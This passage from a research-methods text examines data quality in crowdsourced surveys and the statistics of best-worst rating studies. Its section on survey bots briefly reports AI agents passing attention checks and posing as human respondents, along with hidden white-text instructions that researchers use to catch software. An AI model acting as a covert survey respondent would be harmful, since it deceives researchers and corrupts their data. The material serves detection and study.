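Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, reached the same conclusion from four studies over five years. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives some of the evidence. When shown pictures of things with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant ("brinjal" in India), 96 per cent of the problematic respondents gave the Indian name. These respondents also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people generally do. The researchers interviewed suspected bots by video and found people on Facebook buying and selling worker accounts.

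Leib Litman, one of the researchers, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells screening and so gains if researchers accept that screening can solve the problem. The evidence is still hard to explain any other way, since a bot would not join a video call. The 96 per cent figure covers only workers with a history of bad data, not Mechanical Turk as a whole.

Webb and Tangney (2022) had reported a far more alarming figure, that fewer than 3 per cent of the responses they collected came from humans. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) objected that Webb and Tangney had counted people who never finished the survey, used raw data without basic quality filters, and treated failed attention checks as a sign of bots, although people fail them too. Sulik estimates, in the same Association for Psychological Science article, that 5 to 10 per cent of online answers are junk, depending on the platform.

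For a study of explanations, a rater with poor English may be worse than a careless one. Such a rater can try hard and still misunderstand "exclusively" in the claim about Black Panther, and an attention check with one simple instruction will not catch the problem. The only evidence Dai and colleagues had of a rater's English was the account's location. The problematic respondents also answered "yes" more often than "no", perhaps because a "yes" often qualifies people for further paid surveys. That habit would help explain why so many raters said they had already heard claims that FEVER's annotators made up.

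### Comparing the platforms

Some platform comparisons came from the platforms themselves. Peer and colleagues (2021), a team that included Prolific's chief executive, reported that Prolific gave the best data. CloudResearch's researchers replied that Peer's team had switched off many of CloudResearch's filters. Peer's team then republished its findings with a second study that used the filters.

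Douglas and colleagues, who had no ties to any platform, gave the same survey to about 500 people from each of five sources, including a pool of American psychology students. Their CloudResearch sample also came from Mechanical Turk, but only from workers on the company's approved list, with duplicate internet addresses and suspicious locations blocked. The researchers counted respondents as high-quality if they failed no more than one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, had a unique worker ID, internet address and location, wrote nothing nonsensical, and did not describe their own data as poor. They dropped the address and location criteria for students because they shared a campus.

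| | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked "strongly agree" when told to | 94% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| Remembered which video they had seen | 52% | 82% | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| Had a unique location | 53% | 90% | 90% | 89% | not used |
| Met the full standard | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |
| Cost per person who met it | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | $0 |

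The Mechanical Turk sample in this table most closely matches the raters in the counterfactual study, because Douglas and colleagues also required a 95 per cent approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks. Ninety-four per cent of these workers followed the simple instruction, about the same share as passed Dai and colleagues' attention check. But nearly half could not say which of three videos they had watched a few minutes earlier.

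The standard is strict enough to fail anyone who shared a location with another respondent or admitted to being distracted, so the 26 per cent pass rate does not mean that everyone else clicked at random. Part of CloudResearch's lead comes from its filters, which block duplicate addresses beforehand. But the filters do not directly improve memory of a video, and on that test the approved workers did far better than the rest of the same marketplace.

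On unfiltered Mechanical Turk, 63 per cent of respondents were men and 82 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 48 and 65 per cent of the approved workers. Dai and colleagues' raters of the counterfactuals (62 and 70 per cent men, 91.5 and 81.5 per cent graduates) look much more like the unfiltered group. Some may have invented an identity, as the previous section discussed. Others may have lied only about where they lived, since educated young men in another country would produce the same profile.

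Unfiltered workers also scored higher on belief in conspiracy theories, averaging 3.26 on a five-point scale against 2.46 for approved workers and 2.61 for Prolific workers. However, anyone who agrees with every statement gets a high score on such a scale. The same habit may explain some of the responses in the counterfactual study, where raters judged the false claim to be real in nearly two-thirds of Survey 1 responses.

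### Contradictory answers from well-rated workers

Kay tested Mechanical Turk in 2024 with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so careful readers' answers to each pair should be negatively correlated. Kay gave the pairs to 100 people on Connect (CloudResearch's panel, separate from Mechanical Turk), 100 on Prolific, 400 unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers and 600 who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95 per cent.

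On Connect, 21 of the 27 pairs had a significant negative correlation, as did 23 on Prolific. In both Mechanical Turk samples, 26 of the 27 had a significant positive correlation. The correlation between "I sleep soundly" and "I find it hard to get a good night's rest" was −0.83 on Connect and −0.66 on Prolific, but 0.49 among unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers and 0.42 among well-rated ones.

Random clicking cannot produce this pattern, because random answers are uncorrelated. Kay attributes it to habits such as giving the same answer all the way down the page or alternating between "agree" and "strongly agree". Answers from such workers could show a correlation between almost any two questions.

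Kay then removed people who answered too fast, gave the same answer to more than half the questions in a row or failed at least two of four instructed-response items. This removed 47 per cent of the unfiltered sample, and 18 of the 27 pairs stayed positive. It removed 61 per cent of the well-rated sample, where seven stayed positive and only one turned significantly negative. That pair was about whether people considered themselves Democrats or Republicans, and Kay suspects that workers answered it more carefully because they thought it might qualify them for later studies.

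The well-rated workers failed the checks more often than the unfiltered ones, so the approval filter apparently did not improve attention. One reason, according to *Comparing age differences*, is that academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes, however bad the answers. A worker could therefore click through hundreds of academic surveys and keep a perfect record. In a study by Loepp and Kelly, cited in *Quality control questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*, Amazon's more expensive "Master Worker" label made no apparent difference to data quality.

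The counterfactual study's estimate of the share of careless answers in Survey 2 depends on how careless raters behave. It is 62 per cent if they click at random but only 21 per cent if they always repeat themselves. Kay's workers repeated themselves, which favours the lower estimate, although the platform may have changed between the two studies.

Kay also asked participants whether they were a large language model. Everyone on Connect said no in some form. In the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample, 37 per cent said yes and another 27 per cent answered "English", perhaps because they thought the question was about the language they spoke.

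### Chatbots in the answer boxes

The "yes" answers may have been partly true. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated, from keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine writing, that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise texts. Summarising is a task well suited to a chatbot, so the estimate is a poor guide to surveys in general. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that up to 24 per cent of participants in a later study used a model after the researchers had asked them not to.

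Xu and Malkin ran a more typical survey in July and August 2025, five minutes of multiple-choice and open questions about drones and privacy. All participants had an approval rate above 98 per cent. The survey page recorded copying and pasting, and Xu and Malkin flagged three kinds of people:

- those who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere
- those who pasted something into the survey for every open question
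- those who admitted at the end that they had used AI

Xu and Malkin flagged 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. With groups that small, the true shares could plausibly be from 2 to 19 per cent on Prolific and from 70 to 93 per cent on Mechanical Turk, but the ranges are far apart. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8 per cent of participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which may mean that groups of people or accounts were working together. Xu and Malkin could not confirm that any particular answer came from a model, and someone who ticks "yes, I used AI" may be ticking boxes without reading them.

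Every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried could answer the survey's multiple-choice comprehension question, yet only 67 per cent of the flagged people got it right, against 91 per cent of the others. They suspect that people pasted in a model's text for the open questions and clicked through the rest without reading. Asking raters to write a reason for their choice, as Dai and colleagues did, therefore has a second use in best-worst tasks, because a pasted reason is a warning that the rater may also have chosen without reading.

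Blocking the paste function did not help on Mechanical Turk. In a separate group of 51 workers, 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. About 14 per cent sent no typing records, probably because they had tampered with the page.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five months after Dai and colleagues first posted their paper, so it can't have affected their surveys.

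### How common is AI use now?

The newest dispute is about the platforms that remain. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can open a survey in a browser and complete it alone. Westwood's agent passed nearly every ordinary attention check, but that result does not show how many people send agents into paid surveys. Several teams have since tried to count, and they counted different things:

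| Study | What the researchers counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted text in the ways described or admitted using AI | 8% | 84% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Surveys that a program completed | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed tests designed to expose agents | 6% | 40% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | not studied |

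Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms and used automated checks for signs that software was answering the survey. They flagged at most 1 per cent of respondents on every platform except Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers on Mechanical Turk were inconsistent and showed little comprehension, which is typical of old-fashioned scripts. By contrast, three AI agents that took the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure.

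Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Prolific employs two of the researchers, including Gordon, and a third once advised it. The academics on the team say the company did not pay them. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take part, points out that nobody outside the company can test the detector. Prolific's chief executive has cited the study in the company's defence (Bradley, in *AI agent debate*).

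The funding alone is not a reason to dismiss the result. Gordon and Rothschild also co-wrote the study in which up to 24 per cent of participants used a model against instructions, a finding that reflected poorly on crowdsourcing. The detector's limits are a better objection. It identified all 125 surveys completed by known agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans, but an agent designed to avoid detection may behave differently from those 125 and be counted as a human.

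Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used different tests and found higher failure rates, from 6 to 41 per cent across seven platforms. People they had verified in person failed 2.4 per cent of the time. If honest people online fail equally often, a failure rate of 6 per cent implies that about 4 per cent of respondents were agents. But honest people online may fail more often, because they are in more of a hurry than someone in a room with a researcher. People who copy single questions into a chatbot might also fail a test built to catch agents, which would account for part of the gap between the two studies.

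The largest body of evidence comes from researchers with no declared interest in any platform. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and records of their 712,930 Prolific submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They looked for conversations that took place during a task and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer. They found this in 1 per cent of submissions, with no detectable rise over three years. More than two-thirds of the workers had submitted such an answer at least once, but the 5 per cent who did so most often accounted for 64 per cent of the cases.

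This estimate could be too low or too high. Three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not collect. People who hand over their chat histories may also be unusually honest, although those who shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who refused. But Sehgal and colleagues deliberately selected regular ChatGPT users, who are probably more inclined than most to ask for help. The 8 per cent that Xu and Malkin flagged is compatible with the 1 per cent, because their survey contained open questions, whereas the larger study covered every kind of task.

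Best-worst tasks consist almost entirely of clicks, which protect against AI use less than they seem to. Among the AI-assisted submissions, 52.6 per cent involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range, and 55 per cent involved subjective answers such as preferences or evaluations. Choosing the best explanation fits both categories. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* dates its first detector to May 2025, but that detector screens only open-ended answers. On these figures, about three raters in a survey of 600 would take some of their clicked answers from ChatGPT, too few to change a result. If the share grew, researchers would have little warning. Payment records would not reveal the problem, since researchers approved 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had visibly banned AI.

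A rater who wants a chatbot's opinion on a triad has to give it the three texts, so researchers can log copying from the page. This works even when the answer is only a click, but it misses screenshots. Rilla and colleagues blocked copying and pasting in a Prolific study and recorded that 4.7 per cent of participants tried. They also hid an instruction in white text that only software would read, and 1.6 per cent of participants followed it. In a best-worst study, the hidden instruction could go in the practice trial, where it would not affect any answer that counts. Researchers can also ask people not to use AI, at no cost. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to, and none were flagged, compared with four of the 50 they did not ask, a difference that could easily be chance.

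### What closed on 30 September 2026

After the closure, requesters could still pay bonuses until 30 October and can see their transaction history until 28 January 2027, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Anyone who needs that history to document an old study has a few weeks left to save it. Two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, lost access to the same workers on the day of the closure.

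Amazon gave no reason beyond "an assessment" in the notice on its homepage. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Amazon had stopped taking new customers the month before the announcement and gave existing ones 35 days' warning. Krista Pawloski, a worker who organises with the advocacy group Turkopticon, said the platform had been declining for years as Amazon invested less in it and workers moved to competitors.

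The closure also ended the best way of using Mechanical Turk, through a list of vetted workers. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, tested people with pictures that a reverse image search would misidentify and with questions such as whether the moon ever needs a haircut. Sehgal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that vetting workers across many studies improves the data. Some of the study's researchers were affiliated with CloudResearch, but the independent comparison by Douglas and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

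### Where to run the study now

Gordon and colleagues divide the remaining suppliers into direct panels (which recruit their own participants), marketplaces (which resell access to other companies' participants), and hybrids of the two. Direct panels gave the best human data on nearly every measure, and the differences between types of supplier were several times larger than any effect of AI. That conclusion serves Prolific's interests, but Douglas and colleagues also found better data on Prolific than on Qualtrics, which passes surveys on to other platforms without naming them.

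For a study of explanations, Prolific and Connect are the obvious replacements for Mechanical Turk. Prolific had about 102,000 active workers in the United States in 2026, far more than a survey like this needs. Kay gives Prolific's minimum pay as $8 an hour and Connect's as $6.50, so the $7.50 that Dai and colleagues paid would have been too low for Prolific.

Prolific can cost more than Mechanical Turk in total but less per good rater. Repeating Survey 2, with 625 raters for 20 minutes each, would have cost about $1,875 on Mechanical Turk, including a 20 per cent fee. On Prolific, it would cost about $2,170 at the minimum pay, including the 30 per cent fee that Douglas and colleagues report. If raters met Douglas and colleagues' standard at the rates in the table, Mechanical Turk would have supplied 165 good raters at about $11 each, and Prolific would supply 425 at about $5 each.

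Identity checks matter most when a study compares groups of readers. Verasight says in *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* that members of its panel must have a phone number from a major American carrier, match public records such as the voter file, answer from the place where they registered, and report no implausible changes in age or family size between surveys. If they work as the company describes, these checks would stop most of the people whom TurkPrime found in 2018, but they do not confirm a person's education. Lin (2026) notes in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that nobody has independently tested platforms' countermeasures against people determined to beat them.

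University students cost Douglas and colleagues nothing, but recruiting them took a 14-week semester, and their average age was 18.5. Students are more useful as a check on an online sample than as a replacement for it. If 60 students in a supervised room and 600 online participants rank the explanations in the same order, chatbots and careless answers probably did not produce the ranking. If the orders differ, the researcher has to find out whether age or attention is responsible.

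Researchers can no longer repeat the counterfactual study on Mechanical Turk, where it took place, or contact its raters through the site to ask whether they lived in the United States or still believe the claims. They also can't run a new survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific side by side to measure how much of any difference came from the platform. If a repeat on Prolific gave the counterfactual 55 per cent of the best picks instead of 44, it might be because careful raters had always preferred it that strongly, or because Prolific's workers have different tastes.

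Running the study on a well-vetted panel would still test whether carelessness explains why some raters picked the same explanation as both best and worst. If it does, such answers should fall from 21 per cent to a few per cent, and the counterfactual's share should be between 44 and 56 per cent. The upper figure is the earlier estimate for careful raters, assuming that every careless rater clicked at random.

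### How far to discount the older studies

The date on a paper is an imperfect guide, because researchers may have collected the answers years earlier. The date of collection and the filter matter more. These are rough judgments, and they concern the quality of the answers and not how well the workers represented the public:

| When workers answered | Approval-rate filter only | Vetted list of workers or blocked locations |
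|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | Little discount | Hardly any such tools existed |
| 2016 to mid-2018 | Some caution, more if the study had no checks of its own | Hardly any such tools existed |
| Mid-2018 to 2022 | Heavy discount for percentages and correlations, less for randomised comparisons | Moderate discount |
| 2023 to 2026 | Little weight, even after attention checks | Too little evidence to say, but treat written answers with suspicion |

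Bad raters can distort some results more than others, most of all the percentage of people who report something unusual. In 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported from an online survey that some Americans had drunk bleach to prevent COVID-19, and researchers who tried to repeat the survey traced much of that result to bad data. Correlations between questions are nearly as easy to distort, as Kay's opposites show. Comparisons between options shown in random order are more reliable, because careless clicks mostly shrink the measured difference.

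The counterfactual study therefore belongs in the third row of the table, in the column with the heavier discount. Its finding that raters preferred the affirmative counterfactual to the summaries is the most likely to be right, because the three texts appeared in random order. The exact shares deserve much less trust, and the figures on how many raters had heard or believed the claims deserve hardly any.

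## From choices to a conclusion: analysis, sample size and replication

Dai and colleagues' main finding, that raters preferred the affirmative counterfactual, is based on a chi-square test of the pooled picks, as are their weaker findings about worst picks and familiarity. Readers can do this test by hand and then change its assumptions to see which results still hold.

### The test and what it assumes

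Survey 1 has 988 answers, so if raters had no favourite, each of the three counterfactual forms would have received about 329.33 best picks. The published shares correspond to counts of 395, 316 and 277. For each form, the test squares the gap between the actual and expected counts and divides it by the expected count:

(395 − 329.33)² ÷ 329.33 + (316 − 329.33)² ÷ 329.33 + (277 − 329.33)² ÷ 329.33 = 13.09 + 0.54 + 8.32 = 21.95

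The p-value is the chance that raters with no favourite would produce a statistic χ² at least as large as the one observed. With three options, it equals e^(−χ²/2). A statistic of 21.95 gives a p-value of about 1 in 58,000, and the 6.46 for the worst picks in Survey 2 gives 0.04.

Both calculations assume that the 988 answers are independent, but one rater could supply up to four of them. Suppose 100 raters judge four claims each and never change their minds: 40 always pick the affirmative form, 32 the negative and 28 the mixed. The test on all 400 answers gives 8.96 (p = 0.01), which looks like a clear preference. Counting each person once gives 2.24 (p = 0.33), which is no evidence of a preference.

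Real raters fall somewhere between always picking the same type of explanation and deciding afresh each time. Their consistency is usually measured by the intraclass correlation, rho. It is 0 if two answers from one rater are no more alike than answers from two different raters, and 1 if each rater always picks the same type. Rho would be 0.2 if one rater in five always picked the same type and the rest chose afresh each time. A rater who dislikes the "if we were to say" wording would raise rho, as would one who always clicks the top text, if the order of types stayed fixed for each rater.

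If each rater gives m answers, researchers can correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

With four answers and a rho of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The 988 answers are equivalent to about 618 independent ones, and the chi-square shrinks by a factor of 1.6.

| Result | Chi-square as published | p | Chi-square ÷ 1.6 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey 1, best picks | 21.95 | 0.00002 | 13.7 | 0.001 |
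| Survey 2, best picks | 51.84 | below 0.000001 | 32.4 | below 0.000001 |
| Survey 2, worst picks | 6.46 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.13 |

These corrected figures are only an illustration, because Dai and colleagues do not report rho. Anyone with the answers sorted by rater could estimate it. Two unrelated answers in Survey 2 would name the same type as best about 35 per cent of the time. If two answers from the same rater matched 48 per cent of the time, rho would be (0.48 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 0.2.

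Four answers per rater is also an upper limit. Survey 2's 965 answers came from at most 571 raters, an average of at least about 1.7 each. If everyone gave about that many, a rho of 0.2 would reduce the worst-pick statistic only to 5.7 (p = 0.06). If some raters gave four usable answers and others gave none, the correction factor would be closer to 1.6.

The worst-pick result is fragile either way. A rho between 0.03 and 0.11 would raise its p-value above 0.05, and the corrected worst shares give a slightly smaller statistic even before any adjustment for rho. The best-pick results are much more robust. Survey 1's would stay significant at any rho below about 0.89, and Survey 2's would stay significant even if every rater had given four identical answers.

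### Claims vary as well as raters

A counterfactual may suit some claims better than others. It works well when one detail is false and badly when the program picks the wrong detail. If a study uses few claims, its results can therefore be precise for those claims but generalize poorly to other false claims.

Herbert Clark made this point about psychology in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers were testing people on a small set of words, allowing for differences between the people but not between the words, and then drawing conclusions about language. Judd, Westfall and Kenny made the same point in 2012 about the photographs and other materials that social psychologists use, in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*.

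Suppose the counterfactual beats a summary 57 per cent of the time on average, but the figure varies between claims with a standard deviation of 15 points, so for about two thirds of claims it lies between 42 and 72 per cent. A researcher can afford 600 answers, each from a different rater. The design effect also applies to claims, with m as the number of answers per claim and rho at about 0.09 in this example.

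| Design | Worth this many independent answers | 95% margin around 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 600 claims, one answer each | 600 | ±4.0 points |
| 300 claims, two answers each | 550 | ±4.1 points |
| 100 claims, six answers each | 411 | ±4.8 points |
| 20 claims, thirty answers each | 164 | ±7.6 points |

With 20 claims the margin includes an even split, so the study might miss a preference that the other designs would detect with the same number of answers. Collecting one answer per claim is the most efficient way to rank types of explanation, but it doesn't show whether raters agree with one another. Collecting a second answer per claim lets the study measure agreement with almost no loss of precision. Survey 2 was well designed in this respect, with up to 500 claims and about two answers for each.

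### Models that allow for both

The choice formula gives each type of explanation one strength, u, for everybody. A mixed logit model lets the strength vary. When a particular rater judges a particular claim, type i has the strength

uᵢ + aᵢ + bᵢ

where aᵢ is how much more this rater likes type i than the average rater does, and bᵢ is how much better than usual type i suits this claim. The model does not try to pin down every a and b. It assumes that they follow bell curves centred on zero and estimates how wide the curves are. If the curves turn out to be wide, the model reports more uncertainty about u.

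The Plackett–Luce model does the same job for complete rankings, which a best and a worst pick from three texts provide. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two:

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(u_A) / [exp(u_A) + exp(u_B) + exp(u_C)] × exp(u_B) / [exp(u_B) + exp(u_C)]

Adding the a terms to this model could account for the counterfactual's unexpectedly large share of worst picks in Survey 2, because a text that some raters like and others dislike will get many best picks and many worst picks. But the width of the curve for raters would be hard to estimate with fewer than two answers per rater.

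A researcher who doesn't want to rely on bell curves can use a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the survey by drawing from the raters already in it:

1. Draw raters at random from the data, putting each one back after drawing, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the answers of each rater drawn, and calculate the best-minus-worst scores.
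3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores.

Drawing raters instead of individual answers keeps each person's answers together, so the range widens if a person's answers tend to be alike. The range does not account for differences between claims unless the researcher also draws claims this way. Drawing both usually makes the range a little too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

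### How many raters a study needs

The counterfactual won about 57 per cent of its pairings in Survey 2, so a researcher planning a similar study might want to be able to detect a 57 to 43 preference. For the simplest case, in which raters choose between two texts, the number of independent answers needed is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.57 × 0.43)]² ÷ (0.57 − 0.5)² ≈ 400

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, so it would detect a real preference of this size four times out of five. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises the power to 90 per cent.

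| | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers (one per rater) | 399 | 532 |
| Four answers per rater, rho of 0.2 | 637 answers, 160 raters | 852 answers, 213 raters |
| Four answers per rater, rho of 0.5 | 996 answers, 249 raters | 1,330 answers, 333 raters |

Asking each rater for several answers reduces the number of raters needed, but each additional answer adds less information. With a rho of 0.2, four answers from one person give as much information as 2.5 independent answers, ten give as much as 3.6, and no number of answers gives more than five would.

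Triads need fewer answers than pairs because each compares the counterfactual with two rivals. If the picks divide as they did in Survey 2, about 270 independent triads give 80 per cent power. About 110 raters judging four triads each give the same power if rho is 0.2. Raters read about 800 explanations under either plan, so triads mostly reduce the number of claims they read and clicks they make.

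These numbers refer to usable answers, so a researcher who expects to exclude a quarter of the raters needs about 150 instead of 110. Random answers that the exclusions miss increase the required sample more, because they shrink the measured preference. If half the answers were random, a true 57 to 43 preference would show up as 53.5 to 46.5. Detecting that in a choice between two texts takes about 1,600 independent answers, so attentive raters are worth paying for.

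Small subgroups have the same problem. In Survey 2, 136 responses came from people who believed a claim they hadn't heard before. Even if all of these responses were independent, a test on them would detect a 57 to 43 preference between two texts only about 37 per cent of the time.

### Decisions made after seeing the data

Sample-size formulas and p-values both assume that the researcher chose the comparison before looking at the answers. Dai and colleagues used Survey 1 to choose the counterfactual for Survey 2, but Survey 2 collected new answers, so any luck in Survey 1 did not carry over. Comparing the winner's share from Survey 1 with the summaries' shares from another survey would have been an error, because a form chosen for winning a survey tends to have an inflated share in that survey. If the three forms had been equally good, the leading one would still have received about 35 per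 cent of the best picks on average, by chance.

Subgroup tests are a bigger problem. The reported effect of familiarity on the best picks in Survey 1 (a chi-square of 11.16) is doubtful, because raters who knew the claims and raters who didn't chose almost identically. Comparing the two groups directly gives a chi-square of about 0.1, while testing each group separately for a favourite explanation gives about 12 and 11. The reported 11.16 therefore probably shows that one group had a favourite, not that the two groups' favourites differed.

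More subgroups also mean more chances of a false positive. The main results tables for the two surveys split the best and worst picks by familiarity and belief, which makes 16 columns. If raters had no preferences and a researcher tested all 16 at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 56 per cent. Dai and colleagues report far fewer tests, but a reader who scans the columns for an interesting group runs a similar risk.

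Researchers must also decide whether to exclude raters who fail the attention check, answers that name the same text as best and worst, the practice claim, and explanations with system errors. These four yes-or-no decisions allow 16 possible datasets. Dai and colleagues mention no plan registered in advance, although they analysed Survey 2 both with and without the faulty explanations. The best-pick result depends little on such choices, but the worst-pick result is sensitive to them. If the 725 or more answers missing from Survey 2 had split evenly among the three texts, the worst-pick chi-square would fall from 6.46 to about 3.7 (p = 0.16).

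Analysts regularly reach different results from the same data. Umeå University's *Same data, different answer?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which 457 researchers independently reanalysed existing data from 100 studies in the social and behavioural sciences. Only a third of the new estimates of effect size were close to the original.

A registered plan for a best-and-worst study can be short. It needs to specify one main comparison, the score used to judge it, the exclusion rules, the number of raters, and the few subgroups the researcher has a reason to examine. Researchers can still explore the rest of the data afterwards if they report that work as exploratory.

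### Measuring whether raters agree

A chi-square test checks whether raters as a group had a favourite. Agreement measures how often individual raters make the same judgment about the same claim. The raw percentage is misleading because two people choosing at random among three texts will match a third of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. If two raters match on half the claims, kappa is (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss's is for more.

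Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated with missing answers, and it can treat ranks as ordered, so that ranking an explanation first versus third counts as a larger disagreement than first versus second. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative if raters disagree more than expected by chance.

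*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), whose extractive method Dai and colleagues rebuilt, used alpha in a study much like Survey 2. Three annotators each ranked three explanations for 40 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. One explanation was the fact-checkers' own justification. Two programs produced the others by selecting sentences from the long article behind the verdict. One program had learned only to select sentences, while the other, the joint model, had also learned to predict the verdict. The annotators ranked the explanations on four criteria and could give two of them the same rank. Lower average ranks are better.

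| Criterion | Fact-checkers' justification | Extractive model | Joint model | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 0.26 |
| Non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 | −0.10 |
| Overall quality | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 0.32 |

Every alpha is far below the 0.67 that researchers often want. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that small differences in rank and the annotators' preference for ties lowered agreement, and that the task may be too hard for people. They also point out that comparable studies did not report agreement. The averages can still be useful, because people with different tastes can lean the same way overall, as they probably did in the CLUE study, where agreement was also low. But the result depends heavily on who the three annotators were.

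The average ranks show how much the ties mattered. Without ties, each annotator's three average ranks must add up to 6. If an annotator put every text first every time, the ranks would add up to 3. One annotator's ranks add up to 3.97 for coverage and only 3.34 for non-contradiction, so this person hardly distinguished between the texts. A forced choice would have made them pick, possibly at random.

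Atanasova and colleagues also tested how useful the explanations were. Two annotators read each explanation and said whether the claim was true or false. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was lowest for the fact-checkers' justifications (0.27) and highest for the extractive model's explanations (0.40). But when both annotators gave the same answer, the justifications led them to the correct verdict most often, so higher agreement does not always mean a better explanation.

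### Two repeats of one experiment

Several groups have since tested how well the results of evaluations like this one can be reproduced. ReproHum, a project funded by a British research council, has partner labs repeat published human evaluations of language technology. Two labs repeat each experiment on one criterion, using the original materials, without consulting the original researchers or each other. For Atanasova and colleagues' study, the criterion was coverage.

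Loakman and Lin (2024) ran the first repeat, reported in *ReproHum #0087-01*. They recruited three doctoral students in language technology with experience of fact-checking, paid them £15 each for about an hour and a quarter, and gave them the same 40 claims with the explanations in the same shuffled order. Drop-down menus prevented invalid ranks. They also reanalysed the original answers for those 40 claims, because some of the original annotators had judged about 80 and others had skipped a few. Gao and colleagues at Peking University ran the second repeat, and Belz and Thomson (2024) compared the results in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*.

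| Coverage, average rank | Fact-checkers' justification | Extractive model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues, as published | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Same answers, reanalysed by Loakman and Lin | 1.47 | 1.88 | 1.69 |
| Loakman and Lin, new annotators | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| Gao and colleagues, new annotators | 2.18 | 1.93 | 1.62 |

Loakman and Lin's annotators ranked the three texts in the same order as the original annotators and agreed with one another slightly more, with an alpha of 0.35 compared with 0.27 on the same claims. In the second repeat, the fact-checkers' justification fell from first place to last. Belz and Thomson count the first repeat as confirming all three pairwise rankings and the second as confirming one.

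The ranking that held up in both repeats, with the joint model above the extractive model, is the one Atanasova and colleagues cared about most. This is mild support, because if the two models were equally good, both repeats would still have agreed with the original about one time in four. The other reversal is harder to interpret. Each of the three annotators makes up a third of the average, and even in the successful repeat, one of them preferred the joint model to the human-written text.

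Belz and Thomson give averages of 1.62, 2.05 and 1.78 for the first repeat, which differ slightly from those in Loakman and Lin's own report. They also note that neither team could recover the published scores exactly from the original answers. These discrepancies don't change the order of the texts.

### How often human evaluations repeat

Until recently, nobody knew whether this mixed result was typical. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) observed in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that researchers in language technology almost never ask whether their human evaluations would give the same results if repeated. After many repeats, Belz (2025) concluded in *QRA++* that repeated evaluations rarely give the same scores, even when software does the scoring.

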